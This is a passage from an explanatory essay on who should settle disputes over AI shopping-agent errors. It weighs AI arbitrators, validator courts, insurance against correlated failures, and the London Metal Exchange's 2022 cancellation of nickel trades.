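Someone would still have to rule on the disputed orders. The AAA already has an AI Arbitrator, but it handles only documents-only construction disputes between two parties, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). The system summarises the case and drafts a decision for review (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that humans make the final decision and that there are doubts about how much automation federal arbitration law allows. Agent disputes may suit this approach because most of the evidence is already text, but a human would still need a long time to review 20,000 of them.

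*AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* (Vaughn, 2026) describes a much cheaper alternative, an "Internet Court" in which 1,001 AI validators decide a case for less than $1.50. The article appears on a news site whose writers seem to be AI programs, so it is weak evidence that the system works as described. If the validators run on similar models, they may also make the same mistakes, in which case 1,001 votes would be little more reliable than one.

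Insurance could pay users without anyone having to decide who was at fault. Chan and colleagues list it among the assurances companies may want before they adopt agents, but they don't describe a working scheme. American Express's promise to cover some agent errors is similar to insurance, though it comes from the card company itself.

This kind of insurance is difficult when many agents share the same fault. Suppose 100,000 users each have a 1% chance per year of losing $50. If their losses are independent, the insurer pays about $50,000 every year. If the losses instead come from a bad update that affects everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 million in about one year out of 100. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

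Financial clearinghouses, which guarantee trades in case one side can't pay, have built shared funds for this kind of shock. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024) describes the one at the London Metal Exchange (LME). If a member defaults, the clearinghouse first uses that member's deposits, then its own capital, and then a fund to which all members contribute. In March 2022, when nickel prices nearly quadrupled in three trading days, the LME estimated that defaults would cost about $2.6 billion, roughly $220 million more than the money set aside.

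An insurer would need to know how often agents fail together, and public incident reports rarely include that information. Developers could publish, for each fault, how many users it affected and how much they lost. Without these figures, an insurer would have to charge a high premium or exclude the mass errors that users most need it to cover.

### Who should make the decision

The LME prevented the defaults by cancelling, at noon on 8 March 2022, every nickel trade made since trading opened at 1 a.m., at least 5,000 in all. This brought the price down from above $80,000 a tonne to the previous day's $50,300, which rescued traders who had bet on a fall. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, which had sold at the high prices, lost their profits and sued for $456 million and $15 million respectively.

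No one claimed that these sellers had mistyped a price or deceived anyone. The LME argued that the market had become disorderly and that prices no longer reflected real supply and demand. The UK High Court upheld the cancellation in 2023, relying on a rule that let the exchange cancel any trade when it "considers it appropriate". The judges largely deferred to the LME's expertise and did not require it to consult traders first.

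The exchange also had a stake in the result, because the defaults would have wiped out the $22.75 million of its own capital that its clearinghouse had at risk. Heilbron warns that a clearinghouse has less reason to watch its members' finances if its exchange can cancel the trades that would bankrupt them. One of his suggestions is to allow mass cancellation only after the clearinghouse has lost its own money. A marketplace for agents could adopt a similar rule and pay part of each loss before cancelling any deals.

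The LME's decision may have hurt it in other ways. In the following quarter, banks' ratings of its clearinghouse fell by about three notches compared with the average for other clearinghouses, and trading in nickel declined. But the crisis itself would probably have worried banks whatever the exchange had done, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the cancellation.

Quoine, which cancelled trades on its own platform, had a similar conflict of interest. One way to avoid such conflicts is to give the decision to someone else. CSE, a Canadian stock exchange, generally leaves it to the industry's regulator to decide whether a price was unreasonable. The main alternatives compare as follows:

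| Who decides | Speed | Possible bias | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trading venue | Minutes to hours | It earns fees from traders and may have caused the error | Often limited |
| An industry regulator | Often 30 minutes at FINRA | The industry pays for it, but it has no part in the trade | A panel at FINRA, but only against a cancellation |
| Blockchain validators | A week for Cetus and 33 days for The DAO | They often own the currency affected | None on the ledger itself |
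| A card network | Weeks or months | It depends on banks and shops for its income | Its ruling ends the card dispute, but the parties can still sue |
| An arbitrator | Depends on the rules the parties choose | It may favour companies that bring it regular business | Courts can intervene only on narrow grounds |
| A court | Years for the printer case and *Quoine* | Little | Usually available |

Deciding quickly often means not allowing appeals. Under HKEX's *Market Turnover*, the price from the Hong Kong exchange's own model is binding for some options trades, and the parties can't object to the model or appeal. Traders at least know this before they trade, but a household that accepts a shopping agent's terms without reading them probably won't know if they contain a similar rule.

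FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* suggests that card networks may settle many of these questions before anyone else does. A network can decide who bears the loss before any dispute arises, as Visa did when it made cardholders responsible for what their agents buy.

In the tablet sale, only the marketplace or its software could act before the buyer's agent resold the 600 tablets. Either could freeze the tablets and let an arbitrator decide whether the sale should stand. That way, a marketplace that favours one customer would not make the final decision.

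Nobody has compared these decision makers on the same disputes. A marketplace could send a random sample of its rulings to independent arbitrators, without telling them what it had decided or how much business each side brought it. If the arbitrators mostly agreed with the marketplace, there would be little reason to make everyone wait for an outside ruling. If they disagreed mostly with rulings in favor of its largest customers, the marketplace should not have the final word.
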